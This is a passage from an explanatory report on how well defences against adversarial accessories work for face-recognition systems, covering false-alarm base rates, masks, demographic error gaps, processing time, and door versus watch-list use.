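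NIST tests every algorithm as a black box, so a developer could have submitted one trained to resist adversarial accessories without outsiders knowing. But nobody appears to have published such error rates for a face model known to have one of these defences. The strictest setting in the defence papers discussed so far is 1 in 1,000, and RADAP still accepted 98.0% to 99.5% of unattacked same-person pairs at that setting.

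Stricter public tests exist. *ARoFace* (2024) trains face models on deliberately misaligned crops and reports results on two public collections, IJB-B and IJB-C, at false match rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On misaligned IJB-B photographs, the training raised ArcFace's acceptance rate for same-person pairs by 7.21% at the looser setting and 15.35% at the stricter one. These results don't cover glasses or stickers, but researchers could test defences against accessories in the same way.

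### Far more false alarms than attackers

Attacks are rare, so most people flagged by even an accurate detector will be honest. Suppose a payment network handles a million attempts a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will catch 9 or 10 attackers and stop about 10,000 honest users, so about one flagged person in 1,050 will be an attacker.

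The winner of the detection track in the 2025 Youverse challenge wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean images. At that rate, a system with a million honest users a day would wrongly flag about 34,700 of them. To stop no more honest users than attackers, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 photographs of honest users with no false alarms, but Xie and colleagues tested their random-tile detector on only 526.

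A detector can also wrongly reject more people than the recogniser it protects. The best algorithm in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs rejects 0.14% of honest travellers. Adding a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the total to about 1.14%, roughly eight times as many.

The average also doesn't show who gets stopped. A rate of 1% could mean that everyone is stopped once in a hundred attempts, or that one person in a hundred is stopped every time because of their patterned glasses. The second would be much worse for the people affected, and a test with one photograph per person can't distinguish the two cases.

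### Medical masks, glasses and head coverings

The best evidence on ordinary accessories comes from NIST's 2020 mask studies, which tested undefended algorithms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) examined 89 algorithms developed before the pandemic. Even the best of them had error rates of 5% to 50% on faces with digitally added masks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered by masks*. By comparison, the best algorithms rejected only 0.25% to 0.35% of same-person pairs in NIST's ordinary visa and mugshot tests that August, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*.

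The masks made false matches slightly less common. Round masks generally caused fewer errors than other shapes, and black masks caused more than surgical blue ones, according to NIST's announcement, reprinted in FMLink's *Can current face recognition software accurately identify people wearing masks*.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (November 2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested algorithms submitted after the pandemic began. Error rates had fallen by about a quarter on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, and by as much as a factor of 10 for some developers, according to NIST's announcement as reprinted by beSpacific. Covered faces were still significantly harder to recognise. These results are six years old, and current algorithms may well do better.

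There is less evidence on glasses. Grother used 15 algorithms from about 2023 to search for himself among 12 million people, and a photograph of him in sunglasses produced a strong match, ranked first. But this is one photograph of one man, and he still lists covered faces among the conditions that limit face recognition. Error rates for people in headscarves, turbans or everyday glasses are harder to find.

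Nobody appears to have measured whether the defences make recognition worse for people who wear glasses or masks for everyday reasons. A locator that mistakes normal glasses for an adversarial patch would blank out the area around the eyes, leaving the recogniser less of the face to use. But the training used in a defence could also help people in medical masks. In the RADAP experiments, a recogniser trained on faces with missing regions performed much better than an ordinary one when the mask area was blank.

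Blanking could also affect false matches. Grother warns against giving a network unusual images and shows that very low-resolution photographs of two different people can get a high similarity score. False matches fell modestly in NIST's mask study, which suggests that covered faces don't have this problem. But blanked or artificially repaired faces are a different kind of image, so a defence that produces them needs its own test.

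### Differences by origin, sex and age

Even without a defence, one threshold gives different groups very different error rates. In an example from Grother, an algorithm's threshold was set for about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched pairs born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, pairs born in Vietnam about once in 1,600, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

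The differences can be larger in searches. One algorithm's threshold was set so that 1 in 500 searches for people who weren't enrolled would return a false candidate. At that threshold, about 1 in 16 such searches for East Asian women returned one, compared with 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

Age also affects how often an algorithm misses a match. When NIST searched for people who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Recognition works best for people who enrol between 30 and 60.

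No one appears to have measured how defended face models perform by skin tone, sex or age. This is a serious gap, because a defence that lowers average accuracy only slightly could still cause most of its extra errors in one group. For example, if adversarial training brings strangers' embeddings closer together, errors would probably increase most for people whose embeddings were already closest to others'.

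The closest evidence comes from attacks on undefended models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports a white-box PGD attack that succeeded on 26.4% of LFW photographs and 89.9% of FairFace photographs at the smaller of two perturbation limits. Most people in LFW are white, while more than three quarters of those in FairFace are not. The collections may also differ in image quality, so the result doesn't show that ethnicity caused the gap, but it is a good reason to report robustness separately for each ethnic group.

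### Time at the moment of recognition

Adversarial training adds no work at recognition time, because the network stays the same size and still needs only one pass. RADAP adds one pass through a segmenter, and the random-tile detector adds nine passes through a small classifier. Researchers timed the slower defences on different hardware, networks and images, so the reported times in the table are only a rough guide.

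| Defence | Work for each face | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed embeddings | 1,000 to 100,000 noisy copies | 0.04 to 4.74 seconds |
| REIN-EAD | 16 views | 0.2 seconds, plus camera movement |
| PatchCleanser | 36 masked copies, more if the answers differ | 0.67 seconds |
| DIFFender | Locating and repairing with a diffusion model | Over 1 second |

The processing times in the table matter most in crowds. A camera with ten faces in view that analyses five frames a second produces 50 faces a second. To keep up, PatchCleanser would need about 34 processors and DIFFender more than 50. If DIFFender repaired only flagged faces and 1% were flagged, one processor would take about three hours to make the 10,000 repairs needed for a million faces.

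Searching a list adds little time in an undefended system. In 2020, most algorithms took less than 10 microseconds to compare two stored embeddings (Bruveris, *Reading the NIST Report on 1:1 Face Recognition*). At that speed, checking a face against 10,000 people takes less than a tenth of a second. A defence that produces one embedding per face doesn't change this, but a masking defence that produces 36 would have to search the list 36 times, which could take up to 3.6 seconds on one processor.

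### A door and a watch list

At a door or a payment terminal, an honest user who is rejected can try again. If the attempts were independent, a second one would cut the median kiosk algorithm's false non-match rate from 13.17% to about 1.7%. In practice the gain is smaller, because someone wearing the same mask will often fail again for the same reason. Users who keep failing can enter a code or go to an officer, so the operator can accept some false alarms, a short delay and a modest rise in false non-matches. A rise in false matches is more dangerous, since an impostor can also try again.

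Access control sometimes searches a set of enrolled faces instead of making a one-to-one check. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) studied such searches for airports. A traveller whom the system fails to find can still show a passport, so a miss does little harm there as well.

A camera checking passers-by against a watch list gives them no second attempt, and it compares each person with everyone on the list, which multiplies the chance of a false match. With 10,000 people listed and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, about 1% of innocent passers-by would trigger an alert. A station with 50,000 visitors a day would get about 500 false alerts daily. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the strictest setting in those defence papers, the average visitor would falsely match ten people on the list, so the results are very little help in judging whether a defended model would be usable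 with a watch list.

NIST's searches use a much stricter standard. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes a threshold at which only 0.3% of searches for people who aren't enrolled return a candidate. With 10,000 people enrolled, reaching that rate would require a one-to-one false match rate of about 1 in 3.3 million. NIST counts a search as a miss if the right person doesn't score at or above the threshold, so a defence that lowers similarity scores for genuine matches will also cause more misses.

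False matches can do serious harm in this setting. Grother describes the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches misidentified them. Human review can catch some errors, but he stresses that people struggle to compare photographs of strangers. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate at the same station would give the reviewers another 500 people a day to check.
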